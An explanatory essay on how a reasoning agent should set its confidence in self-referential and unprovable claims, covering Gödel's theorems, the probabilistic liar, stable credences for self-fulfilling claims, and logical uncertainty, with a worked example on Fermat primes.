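# How agents should treat self-referential and unprovable statements

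## What self-referential and unprovable statements are

A self-referential statement is one whose truth depends on a fact about itself. The best-known example is "This sentence is not true." Paradoxes of self-reference go back to antiquity. In logic, an unprovable statement is one that a given system of axioms can neither prove nor refute. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel used self-reference to prove that the accepted axioms can neither prove nor refute many statements of arithmetic.

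Most of the literature is about which of these statements are true, or how to design a language that can safely contain them. An agent is anything that holds beliefs and acts on them, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. It has the more practical problem that it may have to bet on such a statement or take an action whose outcome depends on it, so it needs to know how confident to be and what to do. Some of these statements are about the agent's own confidence, and are false if the agent is sure of them.

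### Credence, fair price and the Dutch book

Philosophers call an agent's degree of confidence in a claim its credence, and measure it on a scale from 0 (certain that the claim is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Titelbaum, in *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, treats "degree of belief" and "degree of confidence" as synonyms for "credence".

Betting gives a credence a practical meaning. Take a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. An agent with a credence of 0.7 in rain expects the ticket to pay 0.7 × $1 + 0.3 × $0 = $0.70 on average, so it should be glad to buy at $0.60 and sell at $0.80. The agent's fair price is $0.70, the price at which it would either buy or sell. The usual theory equates fair price with credence, an assumption that works for rain but is harder to defend for paradoxical claims.

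Credences are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability. No credence may be negative. A tautology, such as "it will rain or it will not", must get credence 1. If two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true must equal the sum of their credences. The credences in a claim and its negation must therefore add up to 1.

Suppose an agent's credences in a statement and its negation do not sum to 1. For example, it has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it will not. It then considers 0.60 a fair price for a ticket that pays 1.00 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays 1.00 if it does not. A bookmaker sells it both tickets for 1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the agent loses 0.20 whether or not it rains. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together guarantee a loss. If both credences are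 0.4, the bookmaker instead buys both tickets from the agent for 0.80 and collects 1.00, so the agent again loses 0.20.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states the general result that prices which break the axioms always allow a Dutch book. In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that prices which obey the axioms do not allow one, given suitable limits on the bets. The argument is weak as a forecast about money, because an incoherent agent can refuse to bet, and a careless bookmaker could take the wrong side of the same bets and give the agent a sure gain. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who originated the argument, both took incoherence to be a kind of inconsistency. On that reading, the guaranteed loss is a sign that something is already wrong with the agent's opinions.

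Rain is convenient to bet on because whether it falls doesn't depend on what anyone thinks the ticket is worth.

### How a sentence can be about itself

Gödel found that sentences can refer to themselves even in the formal language of arithmetic, so self-reference is not just a trick of loose grammar. The word "this" makes self-reference easy in English. Arithmetic has no such word, only a zero, a symbol for "the next number", addition, multiplication, and logical vocabulary such as "not", "and" and "for every number".

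Gödel assigned a number to every symbol, every formula (a string of symbols) and every proof (a string of formulas), so that a machine can convert any expression to its number and back. Many codes would work, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* notes, and the details hardly matter. The code turns claims about formulas into claims about numbers. For example, "This string of formulas is a proof of that formula" becomes a statement that one number stands in a certain arithmetical relation to another, and a system with quite modest axioms can prove or disprove every particular case of it.

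The diagonal lemma puts the code to work. In words: for any property of sentences that the language can express, there is a sentence D such that the system proves that D holds exactly if D has the property. In symbols, for a system F and a formula A(x) that expresses the property:

F ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝)

Here ⊢ means "proves", ↔ means "exactly if", and ⌜D⌝ is the code number of D.

The proof is short, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* gives every step. A formula with a variable x is like a sentence with a blank in it. Filling the blank with a number is a mechanical operation that arithmetic can describe, and the number can be the formula's own code number. Let B(x) be the formula "the sentence that results from filling the blank in formula number x with the number x has property A". B has a code number too, say k. Filling the blank in B with k gives a sentence,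 D, which is about the sentence that results from filling the blank in formula number k with k. Formula number k is B, so that sentence is B with its blank filled by k, which is D.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Self-reference* includes a similar construction in plain English, found by the philosopher W. V. Quine. Appending the phrase "yields a falsehood when appended to its own quotation" to its own quotation produces a complete sentence about itself that doesn't use the word "this".

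*Self-Reference and the Languages of Arithmetic* points out that D refers to itself by description rather than by name, much as "the tallest person in the room" may happen to describe the speaker. The lemma guarantees only that D and A(⌜D⌝) have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning. That is still enough to cause the trouble for an agent that accepts the axioms of F, because the agent can prove the equivalence from them.

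### The liar and the Gödel sentence

If the property is "is not true", the lemma yields the liar sentence, L, which is true exactly if it is not true. Williams, in *Rational Illogicality*, derives the contradiction in four lines. Either L or not L. If L, then L is not true, so L and not L. If not L, then L is not true, which is what L expresses, so again L and not L. Either way, L and not L. Besides basic logic, the argument uses only the principle that a sentence is true exactly if things are as it describes them.

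Rejecting the opening step, "either L or not L", does not avoid the paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* gives a version without that step. Suppose that L is true. Then L is not true, which contradicts the supposition, so L is not true. But that conclusion is L itself, so L is true after all. The paradox also doesn't need a sentence that mentions itself directly. If Ann's only remark is "what Ben says is true" and Ben's only remark is "what Ann says is not true", the two remarks together produce the paradox.

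Arithmetic on its own avoids the liar paradox because no arithmetical formula expresses truth for all the sentences of arithmetic. If one did, the diagonal lemma would produce a liar sentence, and so a contradiction. The paradox arises in languages, such as English, that have a general word for the truth of their own sentences.

Provability is another matter, since arithmetic can express it. Apply the lemma to the property "is not provable in F" and the result is the Gödel sentence of F:

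F ⊢ G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝)

Loosely translated into English, G is "I am not provable in this system". Unlike the liar, which led to a contradiction, G leads to a theorem, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. It states that any consistent formal system in which one can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that its language contains sentences that the system neither proves nor refutes. To refute a sentence is to prove its negation, and a system is consistent if it never both proves and refutes the same sentence. "Formal" means that a machine can check whether something is an axiom and whether a step follows the rules.

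Suppose F proves G. Then there is a proof of G that F can verify, so F proves that G is provable. But F also proves that G holds if and only if G is not provable. So F also proves not-G, which makes it inconsistent.

Now suppose that F proves not-G. Then F proves that some number is the code of a proof of G. If F is consistent, no such number exists, and F proves separately for each number that it is not the code of a proof of G. This combination does not make F inconsistent, so Gödel had to add an assumption that rules it out. J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency is enough if G is replaced with a more complex sentence.

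If F is consistent, G is also true, because G holds exactly when F contains no proof of G, and we have just shown that a consistent F contains none.

The second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The proof carries out the reasoning above inside F. The step "if F is consistent, then G is not provable" is itself a statement of arithmetic that F can prove. If F could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G, which it cannot do. (The related Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs.) F also proves that G is equivalent to the consistency of F. G is therefore more than a logical curiosity, because everyone who relies on F's theorems has reason to care whether F is consistent.

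### Independent sentences and undecidable problems

A sentence that F neither proves nor refutes is independent of F, but another system may prove it. Adding G to F as a new axiom gives a larger system that proves G in one line. That system has its own Gödel sentence, as does every consistent formal system built by adding axioms in this way. Gödel showed that no single consistent formal system proves every arithmetical truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a common misunderstanding to read him as having found truths that nobody can prove. Still, there are arithmetical truths that even ZFC does not prove, although these axioms, the standard foundation of set theory, are more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics. Proving one of those truths would require principles that mathematicians today do not accept as a matter of course. The theorem does not apply to some useful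 systems, because they cannot express enough arithmetic. Addition of whole numbers without multiplication has a complete set of axioms, and so does Euclidean geometry.

Logicians also call independent sentences "undecidable", but the word means something different when applied to problems. A problem here is an infinite family of yes-or-no questions, and it is undecidable if no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. One example is the question "Is S provable in F?", asked about every sentence S of arithmetic, where F is any consistent system that Gödel's theorem covers. A single yes-or-no question is never undecidable in this sense, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which.

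The two notions do look the same to someone waiting for a proof. A machine can list the proofs of F one by one, and if S has a proof, the machine will eventually reach it. If S has none, the machine runs forever, and even after a million hours without a proof, the person waiting can't tell from the run alone whether one will come.

### The probabilistic liar and Alice's promotion

Truth and provability are properties that a sentence has whatever any particular agent thinks. Credence is not, and the diagonal lemma works just as well for credence. Write P(⌜S⌝) for an agent's credence in the sentence S, and apply the lemma to the property "gets a credence below one half". The result is a sentence π for which the following is provable:

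π ↔ P(⌜π⌝) < 1/2

This is the probabilistic liar, a sentence that is true exactly when the agent's credence in it is below one half.

The language must be able to express claims about credences. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, adds a symbol for probability to the language of arithmetic and obtains π by the same lemma as Gödel's G. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) needs no new symbol, because its credences come from an algorithm that revises them day by day, and arithmetic can describe any computation. So there are arithmetical sentences that are true if and only if the algorithm gives them a probability below 50% on a certain day. The same paper gives an informal example, in which someone asks for your probability that "you will assign probability <80% to this claim at precisely 10am tomorrow". *Logical Induction* (2016) also uses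 sentences of this sort about the algorithm's future credences.

Unlike the liar sentence, π involves no contradiction. Once the agent's credence in π is fixed, π has an ordinary truth value. It is true if the credence is 0.3, for example, and false if it is 0.8. Only the agent faces a difficulty, because high confidence in π makes π false and low confidence makes it true.

Statements like π don't require code numbers. Campbell-Moore adapts an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Alice is up for promotion, and her boss is so insecure that he will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence. Alice is so bad at acting that she will seem that way only if she really does lack confidence. Specifically, she will get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below one half. "Alice will get the promotion" is an ordinary claim about an event at work, and it has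 the same structure as π.

Alice's case differs from π in that she may not know how her boss thinks, and then she can hold whatever credence her evidence supports without noticing anything odd. The puzzle begins when she learns his rule. Andy Egan and Adam Elga argued in 2005 that a rational agent would never come to believe that her own opinion on some matter is reliably wrong. They may be right about Alice, although it is hard to see what she should do if her boss tells her his rule and she has every reason to believe him. Campbell-Moore observes that this reply is not available for π. There the link between credence and truth is a theorem of arithmetic, so an agent could not doubt it without doubting arithmetic.

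### Why an agent cannot set such statements aside

One response is to treat these sentences as defective and design a language that excludes them. The usual method is a hierarchy in which each level has a notion of probability that applies only to sentences of lower levels. Campbell-Moore argues against this approach because languages that exclude self-reference also make it hard to express harmless general claims, such as "Chris has some degrees of belief strictly between 0 and 1".

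Self-reference can also happen by accident. In another of Campbell-Moore's examples, a candidate named Smith says that he does not have high credence in anything that the man who will be Prime Minister says today. Smith is going to win, though he does not know it, so his remark applies to itself. Nobody could tell this from the wording alone. The philosopher Saul Kripke similarly observed in 1975 that whether an ordinary assertion about truth is paradoxical can depend on the facts, so a rule of grammar cannot filter out the paradoxical ones.

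An agent that waits for a proof of an unprovable statement cannot in general find out that it is waiting in vain, and it may have to set odds on the statement in the meantime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent who must post odds on a sentence that she knows is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, without knowing which. Suppose she posts 0.50 and the sentence is a logical truth. An opponent buys the ticket from her for 0.50 and collects 1.00, so she was certain to lose. Posting 1 would have avoided the loss, yet 0.50 seems the more reasonable opinion for someone with no idea of the answer. If strict coherence requires credence 1 in every logical truth, she could not ensure that she meets it, however careful she was.

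An agent that refuses all bets is still in this position, because ordinary choices act as bets. A mathematician who builds on a theorem of F relies on the consistency of F, which F cannot prove. Suppose Alice must decide by Friday whether to sign a lease she can afford only on the higher salary, but her boss will not announce his decision about the promotion until Monday. Even if she declines to think about the promotion, she will have either signed the lease or not by Friday evening.

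## How to tell which kind of claim you face

Before Alice can put a sensible number on "I will get the promotion", she needs to know what kind of claim it is. If it is like a claim about the weather, she should simply look for more evidence. If her own confidence affects the outcome, evidence about her boss is not enough, because she must also allow for whatever credence she ends up with. A mathematician who wonders about a Gödel sentence has a different problem again, and does better to ask which axioms she trusts. Four questions, in this order, separate the cases:

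1. Would the claim's truth, or its chance of being true, be different if the agent's credence, price or action were different?
2. If so, is there a credence that the agent could hold without thereby having a reason to change it, and is there more than one?
3. If not, is the claim merely unproved so far, independent of particular axioms, or without a settled truth value?
4. Who will decide whether the claim counts as true, and how?

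### Does the claim depend on the agent?

One way to tell is to ask whether the claim's chance of being true would change if only the agent's credence changed. The chance of rain tomorrow is the same whether the agent's credence in rain is 0.1 or 0.9, but Alice's chance of promotion depends on the agent's credence that she will be promoted.

A credence can affect whether a claim is true indirectly, through an action. Tal and Silva's *Knowledge-First Evidentialism and the Dilemmas of Self-Impact* discusses an example from the philosopher Roy Sorensen, in which a student passes if and only if he studies, and studies if and only if he is not sure that he will pass. His confidence matters only because it affects whether he studies, so it would stop mattering if he could make himself study regardless. A published election forecast has its influence through the number the forecaster announces, whatever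 she privately believes. It is therefore worth working out whether the effect comes from the credence, a published number such as a forecast or price, or the action, and varying that one.

A claim about the agent's own future can be of either kind. Hieronymi (2026) observes in *Prediction and Decision* that you have much the same view of your future whether you predict that you will lose a match or decide to throw it. But if you only predicted the loss, you may still lose after changing your mind, whereas if you had decided to throw the match, you may win after changing your mind.

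There seem to be good reasons to let agents apply the same questions to their own choices, though some philosophers hold that an agent cannot rationally have a credence about what it will choose while it is still deliberating. Hájek argues against this view in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. Suppose you are torn between job offers from two universities, and one raises its salary by $10,000. You would naturally think yourself more likely to take that job than you were a minute ago, even though you haven't decided. Forbidding such credences would also rule out credences about other things. If you are sure that your wife will worry if and only if you holiday in Iraq, you could have no credence about whether she will worry until you had chosen a destination.

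The dependence doesn't have to be causal either. In *Rational Feedback*, Reaber imagines a perfectly reliable predictor who foresaw the agent's present credence in a claim and set the claim's chance accordingly. The claim may even be about the past. The agent cannot now influence it, but Reaber thinks the agent must still take the connection into account. Similarly, a theorem links the probabilistic liar π to the agent's credence. A claim's subject matter is therefore a poor guide to whether it depends on the agent.

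### The stable-credence test

Reaber's main examples involve a woman who can read your mind. In one, she will snap her fingers if and only if you believe that she will. In the other, she will snap them if and only if you don't. He then replaces belief with credence. The mind reader finds out your credence c in some claim A and sets the chance of A to g(c), where you know the rule g. A credence is stable if

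g(c) = c

that is, if it equals the chance that the claim would have if you held that credence.

Reaber argues that a rational agent in this position must have a stable credence. Suppose your credence is 0.3 and you know that a credence of 0.3 gives the claim a chance of 0.76. Then you are 30% confident of something that you know has a 76% chance of being true. The formal version relies on the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, which roughly requires an agent who knows the chance of a claim to have a credence equal to that chance. Write P for your credences and suppose P(A) = c. Then

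P(A) = P(A | P(A) = c) = P(A | P(A) = c, and the chance of A is g(c)) = g(c)

where the bar means "given that". The first step holds because you are certain of your own credence. The second holds because you are certain of the rule g. The third is the Principal Principle. The argument therefore assumes perfect introspection, meaning accurate knowledge of your own credences, and it also assumes that you know when the mind reader is taking the measurement.

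An agent can find the stable credences by solving g(c) = c, where g(c) is the chance that a claim is true if the agent's credence in it is c. Suppose Alice's boss dislikes confidence and promotes her with chance g(c) = 1 − 0.8c, where c is her credence that she will be promoted. Solving 1 − 0.8c = c gives a stable credence of about 0.556. If Alice instead starts at 0.9 and keeps moving to whatever chance her latest credence implies, she goes to 0.28, then 0.776, then 0.379, then 0.697. The swings shrink by a fifth each time, so she converges to 0.556. Repeated updating doesn't always converge, though. With g(c) = 1 − c, the stable credence is 0.5, but an agent who starts at 0.9 will alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 forever.

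Now take a patient whose optimism helps him recover, with g(c) = 0.2 + 0.6c. His chance of recovery is 0.2 if he has no hope and 0.8 if he is certain he will recover. Setting 0.2 + 0.6c = c gives 0.4c = 0.2, so the only stable credence is 0.5. If his credence is 0.9, his chance rises to 0.74, which is good for his health but leaves him overconfident.

The other two cases have a threshold. Consider a claim that is true exactly when the agent's credence in it is at least one half. Its chance is 0 if the credence is below one half and 1 if the credence is one half or more, so the only stable credences are 0 and 1. The probabilistic liar, π, reverses this, with g(c) equal to 1 below one half and 0 from one half upwards, so no credence is stable. π is an undermining claim, which means it is false if the agent is certain of it and true if the agent is certain of its negation. Alice's original boss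 puts her in the same position.

### Why a jump matters

Unlike the flexible boss's rule, the rigid boss's rule has a jump in it. If g is continuous, meaning that its graph has no breaks, there is always a stable credence. The difference g(c) − c cannot be negative at c = 0, where it equals g(0), and cannot be positive at c = 1, where it equals g(1) − 1. Since the difference is continuous, it must be zero for some c from 0 to 1, and that c is stable. A jump lets the graph pass from above the line g(c) = c to below it without touching the line, as happens with π at one half. But some rules with jumps still have stable credences. The claim that is true exactly when credence is at least one half has an upward jump at the same place, and it has two stable credences.

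Reaber recounts that the economist Herbert Simon used the same reasoning in 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani had asked whether anyone could publish an accurate election forecast if the forecast might sway voters. Simon pointed out that an accurate forecast exists if the result varies continuously with the number published, and argued that results normally do vary this way.

Reaber doubts that real bosses and mind readers could produce a jump, because people measure continuous quantities inexactly. Alice's boss cannot tell a credence of 0.499 from one of 0.501. Suppose he always promotes her when her credence is 0.45 or below, never promotes her when it is 0.55 or above, and promotes her with a steadily falling chance in between. In that range, her chance of promotion is g(c) = (0.55 − c)/0.1, and the stable credence is exactly 0.5. This helps Alice somewhat, but only if she is sure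 that her boss's reading is inexact. It doesn't help with π, whose threshold is part of the sentence.

The equation cannot describe some cases. Reaber's "sticky" brain scanner starts to glow when the agent's credence rises past some point between 0.7 and 0.8, and stops only when it falls past some point between 0.3 and 0.2. The scanner freezes at an unannounced moment. If it is glowing then, the claim's chance is about 0.1. Otherwise it is about 0.9. When the credence is 0.5, the scanner may be glowing or not, depending on where the credence was before, so g(0.5) has no single value. Reaber tentatively concludes that the agent's credence would swing rapidly between high and low values, perhaps with pauses. The example does not require exact measurement. Before relying on the test, an agent should therefore check that the chance depends on one credence at one time and not on a history of credences.

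### Self-fulfilling claims

A claim is self-fulfilling if confidence in it makes it true or more likely to be true. The patient's recovery is self-fulfilling but had only one stable credence, so a self-fulfilling claim doesn't always give the agent a choice of stable credences. If a and b are both stable, then g(b) − g(a) = b − a, so the chance must rise, on average, exactly as fast as the credence between them. In the patient's case, the chance rises only 0.6 times as fast, so there can't be a second stable credence.

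When several credences are stable, the agent has a problem that it does not have with rain. Tal and Silva describe a demon from Morten Dahlback's work who makes a coin land heads if you believe it will land heads and tails if you believe it will land tails. Either belief would be correct if you held it. In Reaber's more extreme case, the king of Mars executes each day's prisoner with a chance equal to his captive adviser's credence that the prisoner will die. Here g(c) = c, so every credence from 0 to 1 is stable.

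Evidence about the agent might help, but evidence about the coin won't, because the demon can override the effect of the coin's weight and balance. If an agent has met many such cases and has always ended up at the stable credence nearest one half, it has good reason to expect to do so again. Reaber is tempted to conclude that the agent could rationally keep that credence when it does. But he notes that this reasoning would also excuse an agent with a long record of ending up at unstable credences, which seems wrong.

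Conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule for learning, does not settle the matter either. Under this rule, an agent that learns E should adopt the credence in A that it already had on the supposition of E. Reaber argues that the rule becomes circular here. Suppose E is the news that the demon exists. The probability of heads given E depends on what you will believe after learning E, which is what the rule was supposed to determine.

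Tal and Silva consider a principle that gives earlier evidence more weight. Under this principle, you may believe only what your evidence supports and you are in a position to know. If your evidence favours a self-fulfilling claim, you may believe it, and if your evidence favours its negation, you may believe that. If the evidence is even, you should suspend judgment. But if the claim is true only if you believe it, suspending judgment makes it false, and you must then disbelieve it. In their example, a billionaire will give you a million dollars if you believe that you will be a millionaire, and following this procedure loses you the money. Tal and Silva consider the two-step revision a drawback, and show that dropping the requirement of prior support avoids it. But then you may believe either the claim or its negation, and the principle no longer determines which.

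### May the agent pick the outcome it wants?

The philosopher David Velleman holds that people form self-fulfilling beliefs all the time, because intentions are such beliefs. As Holton explains this view in *Free Will XV*, to intend to do something is to believe that you will do it as a result of having that very belief. When you are about to decide, you could correctly affirm either of two incompatible claims about what you will do, because whichever you affirm will turn out true. Reaber reads Velleman as committed to something close to the view that an agent may directly choose what to believe in these cases.

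Velleman's critics reply that a rational belief must be a response to evidence, and that there is no evidence for heads until you believe heads. Velleman thinks they are generalising from ordinary cases, where belief has no effect on the facts. Reaber sides with Velleman and gives two arguments, neither of which he considers decisive. First, if your credence is unstable, you can become rational only by moving to a stable one, so it would be odd for rationality to forbid the move. Second, he cannot find anything of epistemic value that the prohibition would protect, since any stable credence you adopt will match the chance.

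Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is his, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the record, so Konek and Levinstein conclude that a belief has epistemic value because it fits the world, and gets no extra credit for having changed the world to fit. We can judge the act of adopting a belief by its consequences, as we can any other act. On this view, wanting the million dollars is a fine reason to try to acquire the belief, but it doesn't make the belief more rational once you have it. *Permissivism and self-fulfilling propositions* leaves less room for Velleman's view, because it takes epistemic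 rationality to be about tracking truths that do not depend on the mind, and so treats self-fulfilling cases as unlike ordinary ones.

Two further objections concern what it would mean to choose a belief. Fernandes, in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, finds problems with accounts that identify decisions with beliefs, whether the belief is about the act, as Velleman holds, or about the decision. Joodi (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Beliefs and Doxastic Voluntarism in Contemporary Epistemology*, argues that self-fulfilling beliefs do not show that people can believe things at will. Neither objection applies to someone who only has to announce a number. Reaber's example is an influential blogger who supports a candidate and wants to publish an honest forecast. If several forecasts would each come true once published, he thinks she should presumably publish the highest. That seems right, since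 publishing is an act and each forecast would be accurate.

### How the choice can go wrong

Marxen's *On the Epistemic Rationality and Significance of Self-Fulfilling Beliefs* gives the best reason for caution, using the example of Friedrich. He knows from careful records that his workdays are rarely terrible, and that the bad ones almost always happen because he firmly believed the day would be terrible and became depressed. He puts the probability that today will be terrible at 0.05. If he accepts that it will be terrible, that probability rises to 0.99. If he rejects this, the probability that the day will not be terrible is 0.96. Someone who only wanted an accurate belief would choose the pessimistic one, because 0.99 is greater than 0.96.

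Marxen argues that if a belief is rational, it should be rational to act as if it is probably true. Friedrich always has to see his therapist during his lunch break the day after a terrible day. If he acted as if a day would be terrible, he would book the appointment, cancel the next day's lunch with his in-laws, and buy them an expensive gift certificate to apologise. This would be absurd when the day will very probably be fine. Marxen concludes that "it would be true if I believed it" is not enough to make a belief rational.

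The argument works well against moving from one stable credence to another. Part of Friedrich's evidence is that he will probably not become a pessimist. If we ignore the possibility of a middling attitude, his figures imply that he gives himself only about a 1% chance of becoming one. He is already near the low stable credence, and the existence of a high one gives him no reason to move to it. The implications are less clear for someone facing the coin demon, who has no idea which belief he will form. Marxen's argument removes one reason for thinking that either belief would be rational, but it does not show that neither would be rational.

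An agent that tries to choose its level of confidence can also fail to reach it. If a boss promotes exactly those people whose confidence is at least 0.5, then someone who aims for certainty but only manages 0.45 isn't promoted. A worse mistake is to be wrong about how confidence affects the outcome. Suppose a patient thinks his chance of recovery is 0.2 + 0.6c, where c is his confidence that he will recover, but optimism hardly helps and the true chance is 0.2 + 0.02c. He settles on a confidence of 0.5, and his actual chance is 0.21. This is ordinary wishful thinking, and he can avoid it only with evidence about how much confidence helps people like him.

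### Claims that do not depend on the agent

If changing the agent would make no difference, the difficulty is about proof or meaning. Some claims are merely unproved so far, such as "The digit in the 10³⁰th decimal place of the square root of 2 is 7." Nobody has calculated that far, but a known procedure would give the answer in a finite time.

To classify a sentence as independent, an agent must name the axioms and have a proof that the sentence can be neither proved nor refuted from them, as is the case for G in F. Failing to find a proof of the sentence after a long search is not enough.

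Independence also doesn't settle whether a sentence has a truth value. G has one, but mathematicians and philosophers disagree about whether the continuum hypothesis does. That hypothesis is a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, and it is independent of ZFC if ZFC is consistent. The case for lacking a settled truth value is stronger for the liar sentence, because its meaning causes the problem and adding axioms won't help.

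Finally, the agent should ask who or what decides whether a ticket pays. A ticket that pays "if someone proves S by 2030" may have a fair price close to 0 even when S is almost certainly true, and a ticket that pays "if S is true" would then be worth far more. If a judge will decide, the ticket is a bet on the judge's verdict. If the judge can see the agent's price and may react to it, the agent has to start again from the first of the four questions.

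| Statement | Does it depend on the agent? | Classification | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will rain tomorrow | No | Ordinary uncertainty | The weather |
| Alice gets the promotion, with chance 1 − 0.8c | Yes | One stable credence, about 0.556 | Her boss's announcement |
| A claim that is true exactly when the agent's credence in it is at least one half | Yes | Self-fulfilling, stable at 0 and 1 | A check of the agent's credence |
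| The king of Mars executes today's prisoner | Yes | Self-fulfilling, every credence stable | The execution or release |
| The probabilistic liar π | Yes | Undermining, no stable credence | A check of the agent's credence |
| The 10³⁰th decimal digit of √2 is 7 | No | Unproved so far | A long calculation |
| The Gödel sentence G of F | No | Independent of F, and true if F is consistent | A proof from stronger axioms that the parties trust |
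| The liar sentence L | No | No settled truth value | Nothing, unless the parties agree on a rule |

Misclassifying a claim tends to cause recognisable problems. If an agent treats an undermining claim as ordinary uncertainty, each new credence destroys the reason for adopting it, so the agent swings between high and low credence without learning anything new about the outside world. If the swings shrink, they indicate a stable credence that the agent could have calculated directly.

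The usual mistake with self-fulfilling claims is to take credit for foresight. Friedrich could look through his records, see that nearly every day he expected to be terrible was terrible, and conclude that he is good at predicting. A sign of this mistake is that two people with the same evidence hold opposite beliefs and both have excellent track records.

Someone who confuses "unproved" with "independent" usually can't name the axioms or point to a proof of independence. Someone who thinks independent sentences are neither true nor false is often confident that F is consistent but refuses to take a position on G, even though F proves that the two are equivalent.

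## How confident to be in a claim that has no proof

A sensible person would give credence 0.1 to the claim that the 10³⁰th decimal digit of √2 is 7, but the rules of coherence do not allow this. The digit follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so an agent who is certain of the axioms must give the claim credence 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* makes the same point about a digit of π. If the claim about the digit is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A coherent agent must then be at least as confident in the claim as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, because she can never be less confident in a consequence than in what implies it.

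Yuan (2016) explains in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that a coherent reasoner must give probability 1 to every provable statement, not just those about digits, whether or not anyone has found the proof. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. In *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, Ian Hacking (1967) considers someone who must bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory of personal probability, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Abram Demski (2016) notes in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that no algorithm can answer "yes" to every provable sentence of arithmetic, "no" to every refutable one, and always finish. No computer program can therefore comply fully, however long it runs, because it would have to give credence 1 to all the provable sentences and 0 to all the refutable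 ones.

### Agents with limited reasoning

Some philosophers keep logical omniscience as a standard for ideally rational agents. Hacking instead lets the agent's own knowledge determine what is possible for her. She must be certain of a logical truth only once she knows that it is one, and she can know some things without knowing everything that follows from them. Suppose she is checking a complicated formula whose truth table has four rows. After two rows have come out true, she doesn't yet know whether the other two will, so she may be fairly confident of the formula without being certain. Once all four have come out true, she knows the formula is a logical truth and must be certain of it.

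On Hacking's approach, the agent's bets count against her only if they lose in every case that she cannot herself rule out. A bookmaker who has computed the digit can take money from her if she posts odds of 0.1, but only because he knows something that she doesn't. She would still be at fault if she gave each of the ten digits a credence of 0.2, because she knows that exactly one of them is right.

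Williams argues from accuracy for a similar view, that an agent's credences should obey the laws of probability over the cases that are possible as far as she can tell. If her credences break the axioms of probability, some other set of credences is closer to the truth in every logically possible case. Williams objects that this is a fair criticism only if all the cases she can't rule out are logically possible. If one of them is logically impossible, the other credences may be further from the truth in that case.

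The logician Haim Gaifman proposed a more explicit limit in 2004. His agent assigns probabilities to sentences in a restricted set, and has to respect only the logical relations she can establish within that set using her limited resources. If she considers more sentences or reasons for longer, she may have to revise her probabilities.

Both accounts permit a credence of 0.1 in the digit, but neither requires it. An agent who gave 0.9 to the digit 7 and spread the rest over the other nine would also pass Hacking's test. The 0.1 comes from a further rule, which *A Formal Approach* lists among the desirable properties of a reasoner. Under this rule, an agent who knows nothing relevant to a claim matches its credence to the rate at which similar claims are true. Deciding which claims are similar takes judgment. In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) models fair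 bets on unproven mathematical statements and says that proofs establishing a result only with some probability would be inherently subjective.

### A worked example: the Fermat primes

An agent can start with the claim's logical connections to other claims. If she knows that A implies B, she should be at least as confident in B as in A, and if she knows that they are equivalent, she should be equally confident in both. She can then look for a heuristic estimate, which treats numbers as random wherever she knows of no pattern, compare it with the cases people have checked, and allow for the chance that the heuristic is wrong.

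The Fermat numbers are a good test of this method. The nth one is

Fₙ = 2^(2ⁿ) + 1

and the first five, F₀ to F₄, are 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537. All five are prime, and Pierre de Fermat conjectured that the rest are too. As Scientific American's *Extrapolation Gone Wrong* recounts, Leonhard Euler refuted him in 1732 by factoring F₅ into 641 × 6,700,417. Mathematicians now know that every Fermat number from F₅ to F₃₂ is composite. MathWorld, whose entry gives the state of factoring as of 2026, lists no Fermat prime beyond F₄. The Prime Pages' *Fermat Divisors* gives F₃₃, a number with over 2.5 billion digits, as the first undecided case.

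We may have to wait a long time for a direct test. Boklan and Conway (2016), in *Expect at most one billionth of a new Fermat Prime!*, report that the largest Fermat number anyone had proved composite with the general test was F₂₄. That proof took most of a year of computer time in 1999, and F₃₃ has 512 times as many digits.

How confident should an agent be that there are no more Fermat primes? By the prime number theorem, a number of about the size of N has a chance of roughly 1/ln N of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln Fₙ is very nearly 2ⁿ ln 2, the chance that Fₙ is prime is about

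1/(2ⁿ ln 2)

For F₃₃ this is 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each term is half the one before it, so the sum over all n ≥ 33 is twice the first term, or 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. This is the expected number of new Fermat primes, and the chance of at least one is no greater. *Primes Generated by Recurrence Sequences* applies the same reasoning to the Mersenne numbers, 2ᵖ − 1 with p prime. Their terms, however, shrink so slowly that the sum grows without limit, so the heuristic favours infinitely many Mersenne primes.

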